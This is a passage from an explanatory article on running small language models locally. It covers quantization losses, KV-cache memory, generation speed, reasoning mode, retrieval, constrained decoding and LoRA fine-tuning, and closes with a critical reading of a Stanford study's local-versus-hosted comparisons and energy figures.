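| RULER (finding information in long texts) | 87.9 | 87.4 | 73.3 | 0.3 |
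| Average of eight tests | 68.4 | 65.7 | 54.1 | 1.8 |
| Average with the *QUASAR* training method | – | 66.1 | 59.5 | 34.8 |

At 4 bits the model loses less than three points on average. Its largest loss, about six points, is on LongBench-v2, a test of long-document understanding that is not in the table. The next largest losses, three to four points, are on hard mathematics and programming. At 3 bits it still solves nearly all the easier mathematics problems but loses more than a third of its AIME score. At 2 bits it is useless without retraining, and even with retraining its average score is only half the original.

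Compression probably hurts performance badly on tasks with long solutions, because errors accumulate. Suppose it causes an error that ruins the answer once in every 10,000 tokens. A 2,000-token solution then has an 82% chance of avoiding one. At one such error in every 1,000 tokens, the chance falls to 14%. These estimates are pessimistic, since a reasoning model can sometimes notice a mistake and fix it. An answer of one or two tokens gives the model far fewer chances to go wrong.

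Other small models deteriorate at about the same point. Kurt found that Llama 3.1 8B solved 77.6% of a set of school arithmetic problems at 16 bits, 77.4% in the Q4_K_M format and 68.3% in the smallest 3-bit format. Its score on a multiple-choice test of common sense fell by less than a point. In *Any-Rate* (2026), the older Qwen2.5-3B solved 35% to 41% of similar problems at 3 bits, depending on the method, but only 25% at 2.5 bits and 4% at 2 bits. In *SynConfRoute*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) had a 3B coding model fill in missing lines of Python. It got 64.4% right at 16 bits, 64.7% at 4 bits and none at 2 bits.

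For the newer Qwen3.5 models, the best evidence comes from *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on data-processing jobs that took many steps. The 9B model completed 81.3% of attempts at 16 bits and 80.0% at 4 bits. The 4B model went from 69.3% at 16 bits to 77.3% at 4 bits, but this difference is probably chance, since compression is unlikely to have improved the model. The study had only 15 distinct tasks, so it could have missed a real loss of up to about ten points for the 9B model.

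General knowledge tests can also miss damage to other abilities. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (Yemets, Yaroshevych and colleagues, 2026) tested more than a dozen compressed versions of LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 8 billion parameters in total. Four related 4-bit versions scored about as well as the others on exam questions but lost 10 to 12 points on an instruction-following test.

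All these results are for models with only their parameters compressed, as in llama.cpp's formats. Some software for recent Nvidia cards also rounds the intermediate results of the calculation to 4 bits, which is much riskier. When Counathe and colleagues did this to Qwen3.5 9B with GPTQ, the model's average on ten hard tests fell from 60.9 to 39.4, and it often failed to finish long answers. Its score for finding information in long texts didn't fall. The best retrained version averaged 55.7 on the ten tests.

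For everyday use, a 4-bit version made with one of the better methods is a reasonable default. Someone with memory to spare might choose 5 or 6 bits for programming and long calculations. If the 4-bit version doesn't fit, a smaller model is probably a better choice than a 2-bit version of the larger one.

### The memory that long inputs take

The parameters are not the only thing in memory. In most layers, a model compares the newest token with every earlier token. For each earlier token, the layer needs a key, which is a list of numbers used in the comparison, and a value, which contains the information to pass on. Computing these again for the whole text at every step would be very slow, so the software keeps them in a key-value cache. Its size is

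bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The formula starts with a 2 because the cache holds both keys and values. Each layer stores several sets of them, called heads, and the dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains. Qwen3 4B has 36 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, according to Yemets and colleagues. At 2 bytes per 16-bit number, each token takes 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes. At 32,768 tokens, or about 25,000 words, the cache reaches 4.8 gigabytes, roughly twice the size of the model's parameters at 4 bits.

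Some newer designs need a much smaller cache. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, only five of the 34 layers keep keys and values for the whole text, and the others keep them for just the last 1,024 tokens. Its cache at the same length takes 0.8 gigabytes. IBM's Granite 4.0 H Micro, a 3B model, keeps keys and values in only four of its 40 layers. The other 36 carry forward a running summary that stays the same size however long the text gets. The model's cache takes 0.3 gigabytes at that length.

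Software can quantize the cache as well. García-Carrasco and colleagues stored it at 8 bits for every model, which roughly halves its size. Even so, the cache for a 131,072-token input to Mistral Small 3.2, a 24B model, would have taken 10.9 gigabytes. The model's 4-bit parameters didn't leave that much room on a 24-gigabyte graphics card, so the researchers had to shorten the context window. The advertised context length may therefore be much longer than a home computer can handle.

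### How fast a model can write

A computer running a dense model must read all the model's parameters from memory for each token, so its maximum speed in tokens per second is its memory bandwidth divided by the model's size. An 8B model at 4.6 bits per parameter takes up 4.6 gigabytes, so an ordinary laptop with a bandwidth of about 100 gigabytes per second can generate at most about 22 tokens per second. Apple's M4 Max chip has a bandwidth of 546 gigabytes per second, according to *Native LLM and MLLM Inference at Scale on Apple Silicon* (2026), which raises the maximum to about 119.

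Real speeds are lower because the processor also has to read the cache and do other work for each token. Yemets and colleagues measured 151 tokens per second, about 70% of the ceiling, for Qwen3 8B at 4 bits on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card with a bandwidth of 1,008 gigabytes per second. On an Apple M2 Pro, which has a bandwidth of 200 gigabytes per second, Qwen3 4B generated 21 tokens per second at 16 bits (about 84% of the ceiling) and 57 at 4 bits (about 64%).

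If the ordinary laptop falls in the same range, it would write 14 to 18 tokens per second with the 8B model and take 22 to 29 seconds to write a 300-word reply. That would be bearable in a chat. But if the model first writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning, the user would wait about three minutes or more for the reply to begin.

The table shows measured speeds for 4-bit models. The M5 Pro figures come from Waschkowski, Rathnayaka and Wesemann (2026), in *BaseRT*, and the others from Yemets and colleagues. Waschkowski and colleagues are promoting their own faster program, so the ranges cover only the two established programs they tested, llama.cpp and Apple's MLX.

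| Machine | Model | Total parameters (billions) | Tokens written per second | Prompt tokens read per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M5 Pro (current laptop chip) | Qwen3.5 2B | 2 | 147 to 209 | 5,166 to 7,003 |
| Apple M5 Pro | Gemma 4 E2B | about 5 | 103 to 147 | 2,656 to 13,187 |
| Apple M2 Pro (older laptop chip) | LFM2.5-8B-A1B | about 8 | 129 | 1,180 |
| Apple M3 Ultra (desktop chip) | LFM2.5-8B-A1B | about 8 | 232 | 3,820 |
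| Nvidia RTX 4090 | LFM2.5-8B-A1B | about 8 | 469 | 13,308 (at 8 bits) |
| **Above the 20-billion line** | | | | |
| Apple M5 Pro | Gemma 4 26B A4B | 26 | 83 to 87 | 1,618 to 2,419 |
| Apple M5 Pro | Qwen3.6-27B | 27 | 15 to 18 | 385 to 486 |

A model also writes more slowly as the text gets longer and the cache grows. On an M4 Pro, LFM2.5-8B-A1B wrote 167 tokens per second with 1,000 tokens of context and 140 with 16,000.

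Speculative decoding is a popular technique for working around the bandwidth limit. A much smaller model, or a simple lookup of repeated phrases, guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in a single pass. If several are right, the main model produces several tokens while reading its parameters only once. Published tests on server cards report speedups of two to six times. Yemets and colleagues tried six versions with Qwen3 4B on an M2 Pro and an M3 Ultra, and all of them made the complete chat request slower. The 4-bit model was already so fast that guessing and checking took more time than they saved. A few other combinations of chip and method gave speedups of up to 15%.

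### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model can read a prompt much faster than it can write, because it already has all the prompt's tokens. The processor fetches a layer's parameters once and applies them to hundreds of tokens together. As Waschkowski and colleagues explain, reading speed depends mainly on how fast the processor can do arithmetic, whereas writing speed depends on memory bandwidth.

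Compression therefore speeds up writing far more than reading. On the M2 Pro, going from 8 bits to 4 raised LFM2.5-8B-A1B's writing speed by 64% but its reading speed by only 5%. The difference between machines is larger for reading. The RTX 4090 read about twelve times as fast as the M2 Pro at 8 bits, but wrote only 3.6 times as fast at 4 bits.

Whether reading or writing speed matters more depends on the job. A 20-page contract might come to 13,000 tokens, and a 300-word summary to 400. At the speeds in the table, the M2 Pro would take about 11 seconds to read the contract and 3 seconds to write the summary. The RTX 4090 would take about a second for each. For a short question with a long answer, writing would take nearly all the time.

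Software can avoid some of the reading by keeping the cache between messages. When a user asks a second question about the same contract, the program reads only the new question. Yemets and colleagues found that this cut the total time by 57% by the ninth turn of a conversation with Qwen3 4B.

### Fast models that still need room

Total size is a weaker guide to writing speed for mixture-of-experts models, because they use only some of their parameters for each token. On the M5 Pro, Gemma 4 26B A4B, which uses about 4 billion parameters per token, writes roughly five times as fast as the dense Qwen3.6-27B, though their total sizes are almost the same. García-Carrasco and colleagues saw a similar difference on whole jobs. Two Qwen models with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, took around 25 seconds per attempt, while dense 27B models of the same generations took about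 80 seconds.

A mixture-of-experts model needs enough memory for all its experts, even though it uses only some of them at a time. In the Finnish health-records study, Qwen3-30B-A3B used 61.8 gigabytes at 16 bits and 20.5 at 4 bits, although only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters are active at a time. Such a model writes quickly on a computer with enough memory, but even the 4-bit version is too large for a laptop with 16 gigabytes.

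The same design matters more to ordinary users in models below 20 billion parameters. LFM2.5-8B-A1B takes 5.1 gigabytes in the simplest 4-bit format, about as much as a dense 8B model. On the RTX 4090 it generated 469 tokens per second, compared with 151 for the dense Qwen3 8B. The two tests used different software, which may account for part of the gap, but most of it is probably because LFM2.5-8B-A1B reads far fewer parameters per token.

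## Making up for small size with reasoning, documents, output rules and fine-tuning

A downloaded small model's size and most of its knowledge are fixed, but how well it does a particular job still depends on how the user runs it. The user can have the model write out its working before it answers, or give it documents containing the facts it lacks. Software can block output in the wrong format. A user with enough examples of the job can also train the model a little further.

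### Writing out the steps before the answer

A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 4B model uses about 8 billion operations to give a one-token answer, however hard the question is. If it first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses the same parameters again for each token and performs about 8 trillion operations, 57 times as many as a 70B model uses for a one-token answer.

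The written text also holds intermediate results. To find 37 × 48, a small model can write that 37 × 50 is 1,850 and 37 × 2 is 74, then subtract to get 1,776. Each step is easy, and the model can use the earlier numbers. If one is wrong, the steps that depend on it will usually be wrong too.

Reasoning mode makes the model write such steps before its answer. Alibaba's Qwen3 models use the same parameters with the mode on or off, according to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026). To turn it off, the software starts the reply with an empty reasoning section, which the model has learned to follow with a direct answer. *Exstill* (2026) notes that Qwen3.5 4B and LFM3-1.7B reason by default, so this setting is the first thing to check if a new model seems slow.

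Reasoning can help a lot on hard problems. *Exstill* reports that Qwen3 4B scores 41.7% on graduate-level science questions without reasoning and 55.9% with it. The gain is often much smaller on easier work. *GLOBE* (Peng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 4 12B with and without reasoning. The last column shows how many times longer each whole test took with reasoning on.

| Test | Score, off (%) | Score, on (%) | Tokens, off | Tokens, on | Time, on ÷ off |
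|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 81.2 | 83.0 | 342 | 1,939 | 6.0 |
| School arithmetic | 94.0 | 94.3 | 160 | 1,382 | 6.4 |
| Choosing and filling in tool calls | 77.1 | 77.6 | 51 | 601 | 6.5 |
| Keeping track of information over long tasks | 31.8 | 41.9 | 766 | 2,308 | 2.8 |

With reasoning, the model wrote almost nine times as many tokens on the arithmetic test and scored 0.3 points higher. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026) measured 14 tokens per second for the same model on a home-automation system's local hardware. At that speed, an average arithmetic answer would take 11 seconds without reasoning and 99 seconds with it. Reasoning is more worthwhile on the long memory tasks, where it added ten points for about three times the wait.

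Sorting text into categories often doesn't require written reasoning. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) found that reasoning did not consistently improve classification by small models, and that longer reasoning could add noise. Reasoning helped more on subjective questions. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) describes how a reasoning model can misclassify a clearly positive film review after picking out a minor complaint and weighing it against the praise.

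The effect of reasoning can also differ between models on the same job. *SmartIntent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well small models turn requests such as "make the room brighter" into commands for household devices. A command counted as valid if it had the right format, named an existing device and used only supported actions and settings, even if it was not what the person wanted. Reasoning raised the share of valid commands from 82% to 94% for Gemma 4 E2B, which has about 5 billion parameters, but it also raised the average response time from 0.8 to 3.0 seconds. For Qwen3.5 4B, reasoning cut the share of valid commands from about 83% to 64%.

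*When are likely answers right?* (2026) found that reasoning made Qwen3 models worse on three of six datasets, mostly because they reached the token limit before answering. Powers, Seum and Slhoub (2026), in *More Accurate or More Efficient?*, turned reasoning off for Qwen3 4B after seeing the same problem in early runs. The model still wrote about 1,500 tokens per probability question because it put its working in the answer. Gemma 3 4B wrote 440 tokens per question and got 94.7% right, compared with 97.4% for Qwen3 4B, but it gave more than three times as many correct answers per unit of electricity.

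Software can also stop the reasoning early. The method by Peng and colleagues prompts the model for trial answers while it is still reasoning and stops if the model assigns one a high enough probability. Later in the reasoning, it stops if the text keeps repeating the same points. Over five tests, Gemma 4 12B wrote about 40% fewer tokens with this method than with full reasoning, and averaged 78.1% compared with 77.7%. For now, a simpler approach is to turn reasoning on for calculations and jobs with several dependent steps, and leave it off for sorting and copying unless a trial shows that it helps.

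### Giving the model the facts to read

More reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never stored. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds a passage that contains the fact and puts it in the prompt.

The software first splits the user's documents into passages, often a few hundred tokens long. An embedding model, which is usually much smaller than the language model, turns each passage into a list of numbers. It has learned to give passages with similar meanings similar lists. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and compares its list q with the list p for each passage. A common measure is

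similarity = (q · p) ÷ (length of q × length of p)

To calculate q · p, the software multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real lists contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. The question "When did the museum open?" becomes (0.8, 0.6), a passage about the museum's founding becomes (0.6, 0.8), and the museum's café menu becomes (0.8, −0.6). All three lists have length 1, so the founding passage scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the menu scores 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28.

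Many systems combine this with keyword search, which is better at finding exact names and part numbers. The software then puts the best few passages above the question and tells the model to answer from them. Five passages of 300 tokens add 1,500 tokens to the prompt. An M2 Pro laptop chip running LFM2.5-8B-A1B would process them in about 1.3 seconds.

The model still has to use what it reads, and study results differ on how well small models do this. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) tested a research assistant that searches scholarly papers. Small models performed almost as well as larger systems when the search suited the task, particularly on questions that required a cited source.

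Pandey (2026) got a much worse result in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, which tested five models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters. Even when given passages that were certain to contain the answer, the models below 7 billion parameters failed 85% to 100% of the time on questions they could not answer unaided. Most of the failures were replies that ignored the passage altogether. Pandey concluded that at this size, retrieval did more harm than good overall.

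Pandey's models came from the SmolLM2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, all released in 2024. Newer small models may be better at reading text. In the compression tests described earlier, Qwen3-4B-Thinking was good at finding information in long texts, but those texts were artificial and real documents can be less clear. A user can check a particular model by pasting the right passage into the prompt. If the answer is still wrong, a better search tool won't fix it.

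Adding more passages isn't always safer. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* describes a trade-off between narrow searches, which may miss the relevant passage, and longer, noisier prompts, which hurt small models more than large ones. If no passage contains the answer, the model should decline to answer, but small models tend to guess, as Qwen3.5 9B did on the hard factual questions described earlier. A retrieval system should therefore show its sources so that the user can check them.

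Long prompts slow a model down even when they barely reduce the quality of its output. When Wu and colleagues gave a fine-tuned Qwen3.5 4B longer requests and longer lists of devices, its average response time rose from 1.6 to 3.0 seconds, and the share of valid commands fell from 98% to 96%. The short and long prompts contained different requests, so the added length may not have caused the drop.

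### Blocking output that breaks a format

A person can make sense of an untidy answer, but a program usually needs an exact format. Many programs use JSON, a text format for data with named fields. The shop's email sorter from the first section might need output like this:

`{"queue": "billing", "urgent": true}`

The program accepts five values for the queue (billing, delivery, returns, faults and other) and two for urgent (true and false). Constrained decoding enforces these rules while the model writes. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to valid output. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so they add up to 100%. The first token must therefore open the JSON object, so the model can't begin with "Here is the result". Only true or false can follow `"urgent":`.

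Now suppose a customer writes that the shop charged them twice for a kettle. The model has written `{"queue": "` and will generate the value next. In this example, each value is one token.

| Next token | Model's probability | Probability after blocking |
|---|---|---|
| payments | 50% | 0% |
| returns | 20% | 50% |
| billing | 15% | 37.5% |
| delivery | 3% | 7.5% |
| faults | 1% | 2.5% |
| other | 1% | 2.5% |
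| everything else | 10% | 0% |

The model gave the highest probability to "payments", which fit the complaint but isn't one of the shop's queues. With that token blocked, the most likely choice was "returns". The sorter produced `{"queue": "returns", "urgent": true}`, which is valid JSON, but the complaint went to the wrong team. Listing the queues in the prompt with a short description of each would probably have helped, because it would have raised the probability of "billing" before the software blocked anything.

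In practice, small models get the content wrong much more often than the format. Wu and colleagues asked for JSON in the prompt and tested the models on 2,000 requests. Qwen3.5 4B followed the format in 98.8% of its replies but chose the right action and settings in only 72.0%. Fixing every format error would have raised the 72.0% by about one point at most. Constrained decoding would have more to fix in Qwen3.5 9B, which broke the format in 9.5% of its replies.

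The guarantee also has practical limits. If the reply reaches the token limit before the closing bracket, the JSON is incomplete and the program can't read it. If the rules apply from the first token, the model can't reason before answering, so the software should enforce them only after the reasoning ends.

### Training an adapter for one job

Examples of correctly sorted emails would help the model more directly by teaching it which complaints belong in which queue. Fine-tuning every parameter on such examples takes much more memory than running the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, instead keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small correction to them.

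Most of a model's parameters sit in rectangular grids of numbers, or matrices. If W is an original matrix with k rows and d columns, the model uses

W + BA

in its place. B has k rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W. The number r, called the rank, is small, often between 8 and 64. Training adjusts r × (k + d) numbers instead of k × d. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and a rank of 16, that is 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.8%.

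B usually starts as all zeros, so the adapted model behaves like the original until training begins. The user can save A and B as a separate file, called an adapter, and load a different one for each job. The original parameters can stay compressed to 4 bits during training, which saves more memory. The low rank limits how much the adapter can change, so an adapter is better for learning a labelling scheme than for learning many new facts.

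*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (Christou and Tsoumakas, 2026) applied this method to relation extraction, in which a model reads a sentence with two marked names and chooses a label for their relationship, for example that a person studied at a school. The researchers tuned five models of 360 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200,000 labelled examples each. The adapters had 8.7 million to 121 million trainable parameters, and each run took less than a day on one RTX 4090 graphics card.

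The table gives each model's average F1 score over seven tests based on news, Wikipedia and other general text. F1 is 2PR ÷ (P + R), where P is the share of the relations the model reported that were correct, and R is the share of the real relations that it found. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are hosted models from the first half of 2026, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

| Model | Total parameters | Trained on the task | Examples in the prompt | Average F1 |
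|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | yes | 2 | 0.844 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | yes | 2 | 0.828 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.125 billion | yes, separately for each test | 0 | 0.826 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | yes | 0 | 0.821 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | yes | 0 | 0.714 |
| GPT-5.4 | undisclosed | no | 0 | 0.693 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | undisclosed | no | 0 | 0.662 |

In the headline comparison, Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 0.83 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.69. The small model was trained on a huge number of examples and given two more in the prompt, while the hosted models were given only a list of the permitted labels. When Christou and Tsoumakas trained and tested Qwen2.5 0.5B without examples in the prompt, it beat GPT-5.4 by only two points. Llama 3.2 3B, also without prompt examples, still beat GPT-5.4 by 13 points.

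This comparison is still useful to a company that has thousands of labelled records and wants to know whether it needs a hosted model. It doesn't show that a 0.5B model is better than GPT-5.4 at recognising relations in general, because much of the training teaches the labelling habits of a particular dataset, such as when to choose "sibling" over "relative". A fairer comparison would give the hosted model examples too, or fine-tune it where the provider allows that. RoBERTa-base, an older and much smaller model that picks from a fixed list instead of writing text, did as well as the tuned 0.5B model. Such a classifier is worth trying first for a job with fixed labels.

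The tuned models had a larger lead on two tests based on biographies and fiction. SmolLM3-3B averaged 0.833, compared with 0.578 for GPT-5.4. But OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the labels for the fiction test, so the tuned models had partly learned to copy its labels. On the biographies, which people had labeled, the lead was 0.917 to 0.832.

Cersosimo (2026), in *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models*, studied smaller training sets and a wider range of tasks. Nine models of 135 million to 3 billion parameters answered 1,085 multiple-choice questions on 16 topics, including counting letters, extracting email addresses and judging urgency. They had to reply with only one letter. Cersosimo then fine-tuned models on 80% of the questions and kept 108 for the final test. The study reports results for five fine-tuned models, all of which improved.

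| Model | All 1,085 questions, before tuning | 108 test questions, before tuning | 108 test questions, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 75.7% | 65.7% | 92.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67.1% | 70.4% | 89.8% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 42.8% | 46.3% | 72.2% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 32.1% | 35.2% | 45.4% |
| SmolLM2 135M | 30.1% | 25.9% | 31.5% |

Of the four other models, Qwen3.5 2B did best, with 65.0% on the full set. Many questions had only two or three options, so random guessing would get about 33%, and the 135M model was no better than that even after tuning. The larger models improved a great deal. Most of their mistakes before tuning were wrong answers in the correct format, so they had learned more than how to format an answer.

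A business would probably see smaller gains than these. The 1,085 questions were variations on 158 basic ones, so many test questions must have closely resembled training questions. With only 108 test questions, the score of 92.6% has a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 96%. Cersosimo tested no hosted model, so the study doesn't show how these models compare with larger ones.

### What tuning can damage

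Fine-tuning a model for one job can make it worse at another, because the same adapter affects everything the model does. In Cersosimo's study, fine-tuning raised the overall scores, but the changes were weak or negative on two of the 16 topics: following explicit constraints, such as "return exactly one word", and comparing options to choose the best one.

The same training data can also help one model and harm another. Wu and colleagues trained two small models on 1,000 Chinese examples of household requests. After training, Qwen3.5 4B chose the right action and settings 85.1% of the time, up from 72.0% and close to the 87.0% of the untuned Qwen3.6-27B. It also improved in English and French. Gemma 4 E2B rose only from 66.4% to 68.5% and got worse on the other five measures. It became worse at distinguishing requests that called for an action, an answer or a clarifying question, and it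 broke the format more often, mostly by surrounding the JSON with explanations that the program couldn't accept.

A tuned model can also come to depend on the format of its training prompts. Christou and Tsoumakas trained some models with two worked examples in every prompt, then tested them without any. The average F1 of the models with fewer than one billion parameters fell from 0.778 to 0.373. Prompts should therefore have the same layout in training and in daily use.

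None of the three studies tested whether the tuned models could still write a decent email or fix a program. Anyone who wants one model for everything should check this before switching to a tuned version. If the tuning is stored as an adapter in a separate file, the user can undo any damage by running the model without the adapter, because the original parameters never changed.

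## How far small models trail hosted ones overall, and how to read the comparisons

Reasoning, documents and fine-tuning can bring a small model up to the standard of a particular job, but someone who wants one model for many jobs also needs to know how far it trails a hosted model in general. In the largest study of this gap, Saad-Falcon and colleagues at Stanford University and the cloud company Together AI ran more than 20 open-weight models on about a million questions. On the three question sets with known answers, Qwen3 8B and 14B averaged 61% and 64%, while OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 78%. The study's headline figure of 88.7% makes the gap look much smaller because it pools the answers of all the local models.

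### A million questions

Half a million of the questions came from WildChat, a collection of prompts people had typed into ChatGPT. Another half million came from NaturalReasoning, which contains questions on mathematics, physics, chemistry and other subjects, along with reference answers. The remaining 38,500 were multiple-choice exam questions: 12,000 from MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, and 26,500 from SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines. Every question was a single request with no follow-up.

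The chat prompts are not much like office work. An automatic classifier put 47% of them under arts, entertainment and media, 3.9% under business and finance, and 1.4% under office administration. The researchers also dropped chat prompts longer than 32,000 characters, or about 8,000 tokens, which would have excluded a request to summarise a 20-page contract pasted into the prompt.

Marking the exams only required checking which option the model chose. For NaturalReasoning, a language model acted as judge and marked each answer true or false against the reference. Few chat prompts have a single right answer, so the judge compared the local model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, Alibaba's open-weight model with 235 billion parameters. A win or a tie counted as a success. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe this as a win rate against frontier models, but no hosted model wrote the chat answers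 that the local models had to match. It is unclear even in the latest revision which model was the judge, because one appendix names GPT-4o and another names Qwen3-235B, which would then have been grading its own answers.

A chat score of 50% also means something different from an exam score of 50%. The chat score counts both wins and ties against Qwen3-235B, so an equally good model should win half of the comparisons that aren't ties and score somewhat above 50% overall. A model that scores 50% is therefore a little weaker than Qwen3-235B in the judge's view.

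### What single models scored

The hosted models in the table were the leading ones in October 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Chat, wins and ties | NaturalReasoning | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 8 | 50.2 | 57.9 | 73.3 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 14 | 48.9 | 60.0 | 75.6 | 56.2 |
| **Above the 20-billion line** | | | | | |
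| gpt-oss-20b | about 21 | 77.3 | 67.3 | 73.4 | 48.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 | 89.2 | 65.0 | 78.3 | 55.3 |
| **Hosted** | | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | undisclosed | 88.1 | 76.9 | 86.4 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | 89.5 | 77.9 | 87.4 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5 | undisclosed | 81.9 | 82.9 | 86.5 | 64.4 |

Qwen3 14B trails the best hosted model by 10 points on SuperGPQA, 12 on MMLU-Pro and 23 on NaturalReasoning. Saad-Falcon and colleagues write that the gap for the 14B model is 11.8 to 13.2 points, but 13.2 is the NaturalReasoning gap for the 32B version. Multiple-choice exams seem to overstate small models' ability a little, since the models do much worse when they have to produce the answer themselves.

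People often quote a single figure per model, averaged over all four sets: about 49% for Qwen3 4B, 57% for Qwen3 8B, 60% for Qwen3 14B and 71% for gpt-oss-120b. These averages mix exam accuracy with chat wins. On the three sets with known answers, gpt-oss-120b averages 66%, only two points more than Qwen3 14B. Nearly all of its lead comes from chat, where it is 40 points ahead. Part of that gap may come from the settings. The researchers switched reasoning mode off for chat, but in the gpt-oss models it can only be turned down.

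With half a million questions, chance would move a score by only about 0.1 points. But if the judge is biased toward a certain style of reply, that bias affects every question, so adding more doesn't remove it.

Compression would lower the small models' scores further. On SuperGPQA, Qwen3 14B fell from 54.5% at 16 bits to 49.0% at 4 bits, just above the 48.5% of the uncompressed Qwen3 4B. This loss is larger than in most of the 4-bit tests described earlier, which used different compression methods.

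The study is also a common source for the claim that local models are improving very fast. The best local model's success rate rose from 23.2% in 2023 (Mixtral 8x7B, with 47 billion parameters) to 48.7% in 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B) and 71.3% in 2025 (gpt-oss-120b). The second increase therefore compares an 8B model with one fifteen times its size. From Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen3 8B, the increase was about nine points, which is still good progress for a year.

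### Why a pool of models looks better than any of its members

Because one successful answer from any local model is enough, adding a model to the pool can only raise the headline figure, even if that model is useless. If each of n models independently has a probability p of being right, the pool covers

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^n

of the questions. Suppose ten models pick at random on a test with ten options, so that p is 0.1. Each scores 10%, but together they cover 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. Twenty random guessers cover 88%, almost exactly the study's headline figure, and none of them knows anything.

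Real models know a great deal and tend to fail on the same questions, so the formula doesn't describe them directly. But the example shows why coverage doesn't measure how well the pool would serve a user. To benefit from the pool, the user would have to know which model had the right answer.

The same thing happens with a noisy judge. If the judge decided each reply by coin toss, at least one of four replies would pass 94% of the time. The pool covered about 98% of chat prompts, probably in part because it had so many chances to pass.

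On some tests the local pool beat the hosted models. It covered 92.4% of MMLU-Pro, compared with 87.4% for the "best of cloud". Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge that this lead comes from choosing among more than 20 local models but only three hosted ones. The comparison may be even more uneven, because the "best of cloud" score equals that of the best single hosted model on all three sets with known answers, so the hosted side seems to have gained nothing from pooling.

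The correct coverage figure is also unclear. In one place, the local pool covers 88.3% of NaturalReasoning, but in a table that sorts the questions by occupation, local models of up to 20 billion active parameters cover only 63.0%. Elsewhere in the paper, gpt-oss-20b alone scores 67.3%. A pool can't score lower than a model in it, so these numbers must come from different runs or subsets. With 63.0% for reasoning and 98.4% for chat, overall coverage would be about 81%.

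The occupation table is still useful for comparing subjects, as long as nobody reads its numbers as the score of one model.

| Subject | Chat prompts covered by the pool (%) | Reasoning questions covered by the pool (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 99.5 | 67.3 |
| Law | 98.6 | 69.0 |
| Architecture and engineering | 98.9 | 40.8 |
| Business and finance | 97.8 | 55.3 |

Nearly every model in the pool can attempt to make an engineer's site report clearer. But when the engineer asks for the load on a beam, all the local models together fail more often than they succeed.

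### Energy per answer

The study *Intelligence per Watt* is named after its main measure, accuracy divided by the chip's average power draw. When both chips ran the same Qwen3 models one question at a time, Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, achieved 1.4 times the accuracy per watt of Apple's M4 Max.

Accuracy per watt doesn't account for how long an answer takes. An iPhone 16 Pro running Qwen3 4B at 4 bits got about seven times as much accuracy per watt as the M4 Max, but it took 37 seconds per question, compared with 3.5 for the M4 Max. Accuracy per joule includes time, because a joule is one watt for one second. By that measure, the iPhone was only about twice as efficient as the M4 Max, and the B200 was 1.6 to 2.3 times as efficient. SambaNova's SN40L, another data-centre chip, was about seven times as efficient with the two larger models that the researchers tried.

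In practice the difference is much larger, because a data centre answers many people at once. The chip fetches the parameters from memory once and uses them for every question in the batch. When the B200 answered 64 questions together, the energy for each Qwen3 8B answer fell from 6,449 joules to 548. Based on the study's figures, the M4 Max used about 15,000 joules for the same answer, 28 times as much. That is about 4 watt-hours, which costs roughly an eighth of a cent at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, so it hardly affects one person's electricity bill.

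The Apple figures may be too high. Dividing Qwen3 8B's accuracy by its accuracy per watt gives an average power of 353 watts for the M4 Max and 253 watts for the B200. A chip in a desktop Mac is unlikely to draw more power than one of Nvidia's largest data-centre chips. All the measurements leave out cooling and the rest of the machine, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues put the error of such software readings at 10% to 15%.

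They also simulated a day in which a router divided 80.2 million questions between local and data-centre machines. Four local models (Qwen3 4B, 8B and 14B, and gpt-oss-20b) ran on M4 Max computers, and Qwen3-235B ran on data-centre chips in batches of 16. The savings are relative to sending every question to Qwen3-235B.

| Router | Energy saved (%) | Computing saved (%) | Cost saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
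| Always right | 80.4 | 77.3 | 73.8 |
| Right 80% of the time | 64.3 | 61.8 | 59.0 |
| Right 60% of the time | 48.4 | 46.7 | 44.5 |

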